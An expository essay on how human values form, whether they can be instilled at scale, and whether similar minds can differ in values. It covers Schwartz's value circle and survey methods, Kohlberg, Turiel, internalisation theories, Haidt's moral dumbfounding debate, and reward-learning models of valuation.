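# How human values form, whether they can be taught, and whether similar minds can hold very different values

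## What values are and what the three questions ask

Human values are broad goals, such as caring for others, independence or security, that people consider important across many situations and use to judge their own and others' actions. Nearly everyone holds most of them to some degree, but people rank them differently. These rankings, called value priorities, correlate with how people vote, which jobs attract them and what they hope for in their children.

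Social scientists were slow to study values because values looked too subjective. Oyserman (2015) recounts in *Values, Psychology of* that the concept spread after the sociologists William Thomas and Florian Znaniecki used it in *The Polish Peasant in Europe and America*. In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a standard list of 36 values for people to rank, and most questionnaires now in use descend from it.

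Three questions about values remain in dispute. How do values form in a person? Can anyone deliberately instil them in large numbers of people? Inculcation here means any deliberate attempt to do this, with or without giving reasons. Can people with similar minds and experience hold very different values? All three questions use words with several meanings, starting with "value".

### A value and its neighbours

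Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave a widely used definition of values in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). He defined them as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in someone's life. Values are beliefs about what is desirable that apply across situations, guide people's choices and judgments, and are ranked by importance. Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst does not because it is a bodily need, and a preference for blue ties does not because it applies only to ties.

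An everyday example helps distinguish a value from things people confuse with it. Marta is sitting on a full bus when an old man with a walking stick gets on.

Her *value* is caring for other people. It could lead her to stand up now, phone a sick friend tonight, or stay late to help a colleague. Her *preference* is for a window seat, and she doesn't think worse of passengers who like the aisle.

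Marta's approval of the bus company's reserved seats is an *attitude*. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Attitudes can be favourable or unfavourable, whereas values are mostly positive. The same attitude can also serve different values. Marta may like the reserved seats because they help frail people, while her brother may like them because he likes clear rules.

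The *norm* is that passengers in her city expect the young to stand for the old. She could obey it just to avoid stares, without caring about the man. People can also share a value but live under different norms. In Oyserman's example, two societies may both value achievement but differ greatly over what to achieve, how, and when it is proper to try.

Marta's *personality trait* is that she tends to notice people in difficulty and get up. A trait describes what someone is typically like, while a value describes what they are trying to be or bring about. A friend of hers may value kindness just as much but spend every journey looking at a phone. Some researchers doubt this distinction and treat values as expressions of deeper traits. They can point out that traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality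 Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for the distinction from 2,875 Australian adults measured twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, whereas strong traits were about as stable as weak ones. This suggests that values and traits are not the same thing, though they could still have a common origin.

Finally, a teenager across the aisle stays seated, and Marta thinks this is wrong. That is a *moral judgement*, a verdict on a particular act. It draws on her value, but many values don't lead to such judgements. Someone can prize excitement or success without thinking it wrong to live quietly.

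### Schwartz's ten values and the circle

The definition doesn't specify which values exist, and one could list hundreds. Schwartz shortened the list by starting from three requirements that every human group has to meet: satisfying people's biological needs, coordinating with others, and keeping the group alive. Each value is a conscious goal that responds to one or more of these requirements. Conformity, for example, comes from coordination and group survival, because groups break down if members act on every impulse that hurts others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the independence that social interaction requires. Schwartz derives ten values this way, in four higher-order groups.

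| Value | What the person wants | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and choose independently, to create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise as competence | Self-enhancement |
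| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To hold back impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows and deals with often | Self-transcendence |
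| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can often serve both. Power and achievement, for example, both involve being above others in some way, and a promotion can bring both. Values on opposite sides conflict. Chasing personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's time (achievement against benevolence), and keeping inherited customs leaves less room for novelty (tradition against stimulation). Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Tradition lies just outside conformity, in the same wedge, because both involve putting others' expectations before oneself.

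Opposing values conflict within a single act, but people can and do pursue them at different times and in different settings, as Schwartz (2022) notes in *Understanding values*. For example, a surgeon can be ruthlessly ambitious at work and devoted to family at home.

To test the circle, Schwartz and local collaborators had 25,863 people in 44 countries rate 56 specific values, such as "wealth" or "forgiving", between 1988 and 1993. For each of 97 samples, Schwartz calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of values and had a program draw a map with closely correlated values near each other. If the theory were right, the points would fall into ten wedges in the predicted order. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 maps, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. But only ten samples matched the predicted order exactly, and in most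 samples at least two neighbouring wedges merged. Spirituality, a candidate for an eleventh value, formed its own region in only 42% of samples, so Schwartz left it out. That counts in the theory's favour because it shows that the method could reject a value.

Most of the respondents were schoolteachers and university students, which limits how far the word "universal" can apply. But researchers have since found the circle in more than 80 countries and in children. Hanel and colleagues also describe experiments that support it. When experimenters change the importance people give to one value, its neighbours shift in the same direction and its opposites shift in the other.

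The ten values are still the standard list, but the number is partly a convenience, since neighbouring motives blend into one another around the circle. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, separating, for example, independence of thought from independence of action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the 19 values with 9,590 people in China in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* and found the circle broadly intact, though some values were out of their expected places.

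### How questionnaires measure values

Rokeach had people rank values. Schwartz switched to ratings, partly because ranking forces a choice between values that may matter equally, and partly because people seldom rank their values so strictly in everyday life. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important), or −1 if it is opposed to their values.

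Lists of abstract values suit people with a certain kind of schooling. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is meant for everyone else and uses short descriptions of people. One portrait describes someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and another describes someone who wants to help the people around them. Respondents mark how much each person is like them, and researchers infer the respondents' values from the answers. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, uses 21 such portraits, two for each value and three for universalism. Answers are on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and analysts usually reverse the numbers so that 6 means most important.

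Some people give high ratings to everything, while others give few high ratings. The social-science institute GESIS, which documents the European scale, therefore recommends centring the scores when comparing people's priorities, which means subtracting each person's average over all 21 answers from each of their ten value scores. A positive result means that the value matters more to that person than their values do on average.

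Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana's 21 answers average 5 and Ben's average 3.

| Value | Ana, raw | Ben, raw | Ana, centred | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 5.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 5.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Universalism | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformity | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
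| Stimulation | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Ana's and Ben's raw scores differ on every value, and Ana seems to care as much about power as Ben does about the people close to him (both 4). After centring, their scores are identical, with benevolence highest and power lowest.

The centred columns are preferable because most choices trade one value against another. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a laboratory game in which 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split. In every other combination, including high benevolence with high power, the figure was between 35% and 43%, so a high benevolence rating alone was not enough to predict what someone would do.

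Still, centring discards information about a person's average rating. Ben may give lower ratings than Ana because he cares less about all the values, not because he uses the scale more sparingly. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average can measure how far values guide them in general. Among 54,673 Europeans, those with higher averages were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Some of that link might come from a habit of giving high answers to any question, so the point is unsettled. Having people pick the most and least important value from small sets, as Lake and colleagues did, avoids this problem but reveals only relative importance.

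People may also rate highly what they think they *should* value, and no scoring method removes this weakness. In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues gave 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students a values survey and a test of how much they slant their answers to win approval. People who scored higher on the test gave more weight to values that promote social harmony, such as conformity and benevolence, and less to values that disturb it, such as power. The researchers interpreted this mostly as evidence that people who want approval really do value harmony, and found only weak signs that they inflate their ratings of all values. That interpretation is plausible, but people pretending to be nice would also rate benevolence high and power low.

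Researchers can also measure values by timing people's reactions instead of relying on self-report. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, 73 adults sorted words as fast as they could, and the researchers compared their speed when "power" shared a key with "important" and when "universalism" did. The same people ranked benevolence highest and power lowest on a questionnaire, but on the timed test they favoured neither power nor universalism on average. The wish to make a good impression correlated only with their questionnaire answers. The study is small, and a quick link between "power" and "important" may only reflect that powerful people are important. Still, the possibility that people answer questionnaires to look good matters a good deal when judging whether values can be taught. Pupils who have just spent a term hearing that kindness matters know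 which answer is expected of them.

### Making the three questions precise

When people ask how values arise, they often ask how a value "enters consciousness", which can mean three things. A person may *acquire* the value, so that it starts to influence what they do. They may *feel* that it matters, the way Marta feels some discomfort when the old man sways. Or they may *recognise and endorse* it, meaning they can name it and, on reflection, stand by it.

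People's feelings don't always match the values they endorse. A man who gave up his parents' religion decades ago may still feel guilty about working on a Sunday. A woman may sincerely endorse equal concern for distant strangers and feel nothing when she reads about them. People can also act on values without thinking about them. In Schwartz's account, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and think of them mainly when two values they cherish conflict. So an explanation of how a child starts to share toys may not explain how an adult comes to believe in fairness. Questionnaires mostly measure what people recognise in themselves, and they can't be used with babies.

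For the question about instilling values in large numbers of people, what counts is how far a programme moves the average. Researchers usually state this in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores in a group, and the effect of a programme is

effect = (average of those who took part − average of those who did not) ÷ standard deviation.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 moves someone who would have been at the 50th percentile to about the 60th percentile of those who did not take part. An effect of 0.1 moves that person to the 54th percentile, 0.5 to the 69th and 1 to the 84th. With an effect of 0.25, a randomly chosen participant will score higher than a randomly chosen non-participant about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the programme did nothing.

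A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is modest in raw answers. On the European portrait of a person who wants to help those around them, the standard deviation is almost exactly one step of the six-step scale. The average would therefore shift by 0.25 if one respondent in four moved up a single step and nobody else moved. It could also shift that much if everyone moved a little, and the average alone doesn't show which happened. The same raw change is larger in standard deviations when a group's members were much alike to begin with.

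"Similar" also needs defining when we ask whether similar minds can hold very different values. Two people may be alike in *felt experience*, so that the same things hurt, please and frighten them in the same way. They may be alike in *brain and genes*, as identical twins nearly are, or in *knowledge and reasoning*, knowing the same facts and drawing the same conclusions from them. Identical twins can believe quite different things, and two unrelated economists may share every premise. It is therefore consistent to think that twins often differ in their values and that two fully informed, flawless reasoners never could.

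"Different values" is just as vague. The mildest difference is in *ranking*, as when two people both value freedom and security but order them differently. Schwartz's questionnaires detect differences of this kind.

People may instead rank values the same way but differ in their *application*. Hanel and colleagues report a study in which people in Brazil, India and the UK described situations where a given value was relevant. For equality, some thought of treating all children alike, some of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. Only Indians mentioned caste. But answers also varied a great deal within each country, and it was rare for more than half of a country's participants to give the same kind of example.

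People differ most deeply in their *ultimate values*, the things they care about for their own sake. The standard questionnaires barely detect these differences. Rokeach had listed ends and ways of behaving separately, but Schwartz found no trace of the division in people's answers and dropped it. When 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both as ends and as ways of behaving, the ratings were nearly the same. That is a sensible reason to simplify a survey, but it also means that a father who wants wealth for its own sake can get the same score as one who wants it only to keep his children out of poverty.

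## Theories of moral development: reasoning, internalisation and intuition

Psychologists have four main accounts of how children come to hold moral values. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children work morality out by reasoning, in stages. Elliot Turiel agreed that children work it out, but thought they understand very early that harm is wrong. Theorists of internalisation start from the rules that parents impose and ask how children come to hold them as their own. Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgements usually come from quick feelings, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

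All four are mainly about how people should treat one another, so they are much more relevant to values such as benevolence, universalism and conformity than to stimulation or achievement.

### Piaget and Kohlberg: reasoning in stages

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Piaget told children about a boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups when he opens a door, and another who breaks one cup while sneaking some jam. Younger children tended to call the first boy naughtier because he did more damage, while older children judged the boys by their intentions. Piaget thought this change depended a lot on the company children keep. A small child gets rules from adults, who are bigger and know more, and treats the rules as fixed. Other children can argue back, and by playing with them the child learns that people make rules and can agree to change them.

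Kohlberg extended the idea to adolescents and adults at a time when many psychologists saw morality as habits built by reward and punishment. He presented people with dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz has a dying wife, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

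Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons, whether they answered yes or no. According to BMCC's *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Development* (2021), the interviewer then asked whether Heinz had a right to steal, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the answers into three levels, each with two stages. People can argue for either answer at every level, as in these examples, which resemble the sample answers in Baylor University's *Moral Development*.

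| Level | What makes an act right | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional (stages 1 and 2) | What happens to the person who does it | Heinz will be happier if his wife lives | Heinz will go to prison |
| Conventional (stages 3 and 4) | What others expect of a good person, and what keeps society in order | A good husband looks after his wife | Nobody would be safe if people broke the law whenever they had a good reason |
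| Postconventional (stages 5 and 6) | Principles by which one can judge the laws themselves | A life matters more than property, and laws can be unjust | Other sick people may need the drug as badly, and their lives count equally |

In Kohlberg's theory, children move up a stage when they become able to see a situation from other people's points of view and find problems that their old way of reasoning can't solve. A boy who thinks in terms of returned favours (stage 2) can't explain why anyone should help a stranger who will never repay them. Once he can imagine how others see him, he can answer that a good person helps and that people trust good people (stage 3). He can't use this reasoning to choose between two friends who make opposite demands, so he looks for rules that bind everyone (stage 4). If the rules seem unjust, he has to ask what rules are for (stage 5). Because each stage solves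 problems that the previous one couldn't, Kohlberg expected people to go through the stages in order and seldom fall back.

Kohlberg's first evidence came from 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16, whom he interviewed for his doctorate in the 1950s. The older boys gave more of the higher-stage answers. That alone couldn't show that each boy moves through the stages in the same order, so Kohlberg and his colleagues re-interviewed 58 of them every three or four years for two decades. The men moved up in the expected order and almost never moved back. Few got beyond stage 4, though, and stage 6 was so rare that the researchers removed it from their scoring manual.

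This is good evidence that moral reasoning develops in a regular order, at least up to stage 4. We learn less from it about values. Kohlberg's method can place two people at the same stage even when they disagree about Heinz because one cares more about loyalty and the other more about law.

Carol Gilligan, a colleague of Kohlberg's at Harvard, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his scale from interviews with boys and then used it to measure girls. She described two eleven-year-olds. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife alone and ill, and wanted him to talk to the druggist again or find another way to raise the money. Jake's answer scores higher on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning just as seriously as Jake, but from an *ethic of care*, concerned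 with who will get hurt and how to keep relationships intact, rather than an ethic of justice, concerned with whose right should win.

Kohlberg's defenders replied that women don't score lower on the scale. The psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies in 1984 and found that most showed no difference between the sexes. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the research on the two kinds of reasoning and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men, by about 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning slightly more than women, by about 0.19. Gilligan seems to have been right that the scale neglects care, but care isn't a distinctively female way of thinking.

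The cross-cultural objection to Kohlberg's theory is stronger. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the lower stages almost everywhere, but stage 5 in none of the traditional village societies. Kohlberg could answer that village life gives people fewer occasions to compare legal systems or argue about constitutions. But Snarey also found thoughtful arguments that the scoring manual didn't cover, such as those about communal solidarity on an Israeli kibbutz. The highest stages may therefore reflect the political philosophy of liberal democracies as much as the growth of reason.

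### Turiel: harm and convention

Piaget and Kohlberg both believed that young children confuse morality with convention. Turiel suspected that the questions they asked children were too hard. Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma mixes life, law, property and marriage, and a five-year-old who is confused by it may still be able to tell morality from convention in a simpler case.

With Larry Nucci, he developed a short interview about broken rules. Suppose one child pushes another off a swing, and a third comes to school in pyjamas. For each act, the interviewer asks questions like these:

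- Is it all right to do that?
- Would it be all right if there were no rule against it?
- Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?
- Could people change the rule?
- Would it be all right in another school or another country?

Young children usually say that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pushing would still be wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children of three and four typically say that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it, and explain that it hurts.

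Turiel argues that children learn different things from the two kinds of act. When a child hits someone, the victim cries whatever the rules are, but when a child wears pyjamas to school, nothing bad happens until somebody objects. Children conclude from many such episodes that some acts are wrong because of what they do to people, and others only because they break a rule set by authority or agreement. They also come to treat some choices, such as whom to be friends with, as their own business. Later development consists largely of weighing these concerns against each other and learning new facts.

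But people in different cultures may draw the line between morality and convention in different places. In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported on interviews in Orissa, in eastern India, where many people thought it gravely wrong for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. They also didn't think anyone could change the rule. To an American this looks like a convention. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the people of Orissa believed such acts would harm the dead father's soul. If so, they share the American's concern about harm but disagree about the facts.

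Turiel's group made a similar argument about abortion in the United States, where people who think life begins at conception are more likely to condemn it. Haidt pointed out that people who already feel abortion is wrong may adopt this belief because it supports that feeling. This matters for whether similar minds can hold different values, because an apparent disagreement about facts may be about values, and vice versa.

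To get round the problem, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about invented offences with no victim, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning the toilet with the national flag. In Haidt's summary, most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still called the acts wrong, and wrong everywhere. That summary leaves out a large difference between groups. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) note in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that well-off participants in Philadelphia mostly said such acts were not wrong if they hurt nobody. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, were the ones who condemned them.

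So Turiel's line between harm and convention fits some groups better than others. His narrower claim, that most children think unprovoked violence is wrong, has held up well in the places researchers have studied. Children disagree more about using force to defend their honour or on an authority's orders. Researchers still dispute whether everything people treat as moral comes down to harm, fairness and rights.

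### Internalisation: how an imposed rule becomes one's own

The theories described so far give parents only a small role, but a parent is usually the one who stops a toddler from hitting his sister. The toddler obeys because the parent is there. Theorists of internalisation try to explain why he later holds back when nobody is watching.

Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, compared what parents do when a child hurts someone. They can threaten or punish the child, withdraw their affection, or point out the victim's distress and the child's part in it ("You pushed her, and now she's crying"). Hoffman called the last of these *induction*. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein reported that American twelve-year-olds whose mothers relied on induction tended to show more guilt about wrongdoing and more consideration for others, while those whose mothers relied on force tended to show less.

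Hoffman explained this by empathy. Very young children get upset when others are upset. Induction brings up this feeling by drawing the child's attention to the victim. It also tells the child that he caused the distress, which turns the feeling into guilt. After enough episodes, just thinking about hurting someone makes him feel guilty. He remembers the idea but forgets that a parent gave it to him, so it seems to be his own. The parent has to apply some pressure or the child won't listen, but with too much he'll think about the punishment instead of the victim.

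One objection is that the causation may run from child to parent. Parents may reason with easygoing children because it works, and shout at difficult children because other methods fail. Hoffman replied that parents have far more power than children to decide how these encounters go. That's true, but children may still influence their parents, and a correlation can't distinguish that influence from the parents' influence on them.

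Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no single method of discipline works for every child and every misdeed. They divided internalisation into two steps, in which the child must first *perceive* the parent's message accurately and then *accept* it. Suppose a father shouts at his son for lying about a broken window. The boy may think his father is angry about the window rather than the lie. Or he may understand that the issue is honesty but reject the message, because the punishment seems unfair or because he's angry with his father.

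Clear and consistent messages help with the first step. A warm relationship, punishment that seems fair and the child's sense that he reached the conclusion himself help with the second. Separating the steps explains how a teenager can describe her parents' values exactly and still reject those values, which Hoffman's account doesn't easily cover. The theory has so many conditions that it could be stretched to fit almost any outcome. But researchers can test the two steps separately by asking children what their parents value, checking the answers with the parents, and then asking the children what they value themselves.

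Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of self-determination theory, added that a person can internalise a rule to different degrees. Consider Lena, who visits her grandmother every Sunday:

- **External regulation:** she goes because her parents will stop her allowance if she doesn't.
- **Introjection:** nobody makes her go, but she would feel guilty if she stayed at home.
- **Identification:** she thinks that looking after her grandmother is important.
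- **Integration:** the visits also fit with the other things she cares about and the kind of person she wants to be.

If Lena simply enjoys the visits, there is nothing to internalise. In 1989 Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren why they did things such as homework. Children who gave one reason were more likely to also give reasons next to it on this scale than reasons far from it. That supports the order of the steps, though people don't have to pass through all of them.

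Deci and Ryan think people move towards endorsement when they feel competent, close to the people around them, and free to choose. In a 1994 experiment, Deci and his colleagues gave students the dull task of watching for dots of light on a screen. They varied whether they explained the point of the task, admitted that it was boring, and worded the instructions as a choice. When they did at least two of these things, the students who carried on in their free time tended to be the ones who valued the task, but when they did one or none, the students who carried on tended to value it less, as if they were acting from guilt or pressure. However, watching dots for a few minutes is very different from learning to be honest.

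Deci and Ryan define autonomy as endorsing what one does. They use this definition to answer critics who call autonomy a Western ideal, since a person can wholeheartedly endorse obeying her elders. In 2003 Valery Chirkov, Ryan and others found that people in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States who endorsed their own practices more fully also reported greater well-being. A harder problem is that people can endorse bad values. A boy who grows up among warm, patient racists who give him reasons and let him make up his own mind might become a sincere racist. Deci and Ryan doubt that people can fully integrate values that frustrate basic psychological needs, but it isn't clear that this limit would keep him from becoming one.

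### Haidt: intuition first

Haidt thinks psychologists have overrated reasoning. He illustrates his *social intuitionist model* with a conversation. A friend tells you that a man named Robert treated her badly, and you feel at once that he was in the wrong. If someone challenges you, you look for reasons to support this verdict. You then pass the reasons on to other people, who may change their minds if what you say gives them a new feeling about Robert. Your friend's disapproval also influences you directly, without any argument.

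Haidt allows that private thought can change a moral judgement in two ways. You may put yourself in Robert's place and find that you now sympathise with him, or you may reason to a conclusion that goes against your feelings. He thinks the second is rare except among philosophers. His account describes how people judge, and he doesn't recommend that they judge this way.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested whether feelings can cause moral judgements. They hypnotised people and told them they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". The participants then condemned the behaviour in short stories more harshly when the stories contained their word. So a feeling with no rational connection to an act can make people judge it more harshly. But the stories were already mildly disgusting, so the experiment is weaker evidence that feelings can produce moral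 judgements on their own.

Haidt compares the way these feelings develop to the way babies learn speech sounds. Babies can tell apart sounds from many languages, but lose some of this ability for sounds that the language around them doesn't use. He thinks children are similarly ready to develop intuitions about fairness, loyalty, purity and other matters, and that their culture strengthens some and lets others fade. Much of this happens through practice. A child in Orissa learns when to take off his shoes, which rooms are pure, and how to touch his head to an elder's feet. When he later hears religious teachings about purity, they seem obviously true.

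Haidt gives particular weight to the influence of other children. He cites Yasuko Minoura's research on Japanese children whose fathers had been posted to California. Those who spent a few years there between the ages of about 9 and 15 picked up American ways of feeling about friendship, while those who came later could describe the American norms but didn't feel them. Minoura studied how children behave with friends, so this is only indirect evidence about moral values.

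#### The dumbfounding interviews

The most famous evidence for Haidt's view comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but still said it was wrong, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. The share of students who approved rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt recalled that some students were flustered, while others calmly said that they couldn't explain it and it was just wrong.

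Haidt argued that if reasons had produced the verdict, losing the reasons should have changed it. Royzman and colleagues doubted that the students had lost their reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

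The researchers then interviewed 28 students themselves, 21 of whom disapproved. Fifteen of these said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of those who could explain it said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm were possible.

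In a stricter test, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and four of these had disapproved of the act. After the researchers questioned the four about the inconsistency, only one was still dumbfounded.

That may be too strict. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, reply that agreeing with a reason when someone offers it doesn't show that a person's verdict depends on it. When they excluded only people who had also mentioned the reason unprompted, dumbfounding reappeared. They add that confronting people with their inconsistencies is itself a form of social pressure, so it's odd to use it in a test of whether social pressure explains dumbfounding.

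McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested for moral dumbfounding outside the West. They gave four stories to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indians, and about half of each group chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" at least once. For the story of Julie and Mark, 17% of the Chinese students and 18% of the Indians chose it. Some may have done so to save effort, because anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it out. More surprisingly, 19% of the Chinese students and 11% of the Indians were dumbfounded by Heinz, a dilemma that people are expected to reason about.

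Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested, and it isn't confined to taboos. It also proves less than he hoped, because someone who can't give a reason for a judgment now may have first reached it by reasoning, even if it has since become an intuition. For example, a woman who became a vegetarian at twenty after reading about farms may have forgotten the arguments by forty but feel sick at the smell of bacon.

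### What each account predicts about teaching

In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg pointed out that teachers practise moral education all the time, whether or not they call it that. He thought they could avoid both indoctrination and the view that all values are equally good only by working from a well-founded account of moral development. In practice, this meant having pupils discuss dilemmas with classmates who reason at a slightly higher stage, while the teacher asks questions. If he was right, pupils will give better reasons after such lessons, but they won't necessarily agree on dilemmas such as Heinz's. The method would therefore be of little help in teaching a whole generation to rank, say, loyalty above freedom.

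Turiel's theory implies that teachers should fit the explanation to the kind of rule. "It hurts her" is a good reason not to hit, and "that's what we've agreed here" is a good reason to raise a hand before speaking. Children who distinguish moral rules from conventions should find "because I say so" unconvincing as a reason not to hit. Where people disagree because they have different factual beliefs, teaching them the facts may change their judgements without changing their values.

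Theories of internalisation suggest that schools should get good results by explaining harm, giving reasons and leaving pupils some choice, with no more pressure than it takes to get their attention. A school that relies on prizes and detentions might do just as well while teachers are watching. The difference should show up after the prizes stop, so a questionnaire on the last day of term could easily miss it.

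Haidt expects little from lessons in moral reasoning, because people seldom use thinking skills from the classroom anywhere else. He would instead change the group around the child, following the model of the "just community" schools that Kohlberg set up in the 1970s. Students there made and enforced the rules, and students and teachers had one vote each. According to Kohlberg's theory, any success came from the arguments at the meetings, whereas according to Haidt's, much of it came from years of living as equals among friends who took fairness seriously. Testing these explanations would require comparing a school where pupils debate the rules but have no vote with one where they vote but hardly debate.

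## Theories that explain values by reward and learning

Haidt thinks that practice strengthens some of a child's moral feelings and lets others fade, but he says little about how this happens. According to reward theories, it happens through learning. A few things feel good or bad from birth, such as sweetness, pain and perhaps a smiling face, and people learn to value or avoid other things that lead to these. This kind of learning could produce ambition or a love of music as well as kindness, so reward theories cover more of the values in Schwartz's circle than theories of moral development do.

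### The prediction-error rule

The simplest version is a rule from research on animal learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how rewarding something is, and corrects it after each experience:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here r is the reward received, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the *prediction error*, or how much better or worse things went than expected.

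Suppose a baby drinks from a juice pouch for the first time. The pouch means nothing to her yet, so V is 0. If the sweetness counts as a reward of 1 and her learning rate is 0.2, the first three drinks go like this:

| Drink | V before | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.488 |

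The steps shrink because the juice surprises her less each time. After ten drinks V is about 0.89. If the pouches were empty from then on, each one would lower V by a fifth.

The rule also seems to describe the activity of dopamine neurons in the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came on before the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their activity dipped. Prediction errors would follow the same pattern.

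A small change to the rule lets value spread to earlier steps. The learner counts the value of whatever comes next, slightly discounted, as part of the reward. Suppose the baby's mother keeps the pouches in the fridge, and the discount is 0.9. When the fridge door next opens after the third drink and the pouch appears, the door gains a value of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.488, or about 0.09, even though the door itself gives no reward.

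Something that begins as a means can become a goal. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, points out that animals will work for tokens that experimenters have paired with food, even if the work itself never brings food. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, therefore identifies human values with the brain's representations of these learned estimates of value, rather than with the rewards behind them.

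### Habits, plans and moral judgement

A learner can evaluate an action in two ways. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and experimenters then pair the food with illness so that the rat no longer wants it. A rat with little training presses less when it returns to the lever, because it knows the lever brings that food. This is *model-based* evaluation, in which the learner predicts an action's outcome and judges how good that outcome is. After very long training, a rat will often keep pressing for food it no longer wants. This is *model-free*, or habit-like, evaluation, in which the value has become attached to the action itself. Model-free evaluation takes less computation but adjusts slowly when circumstances change.

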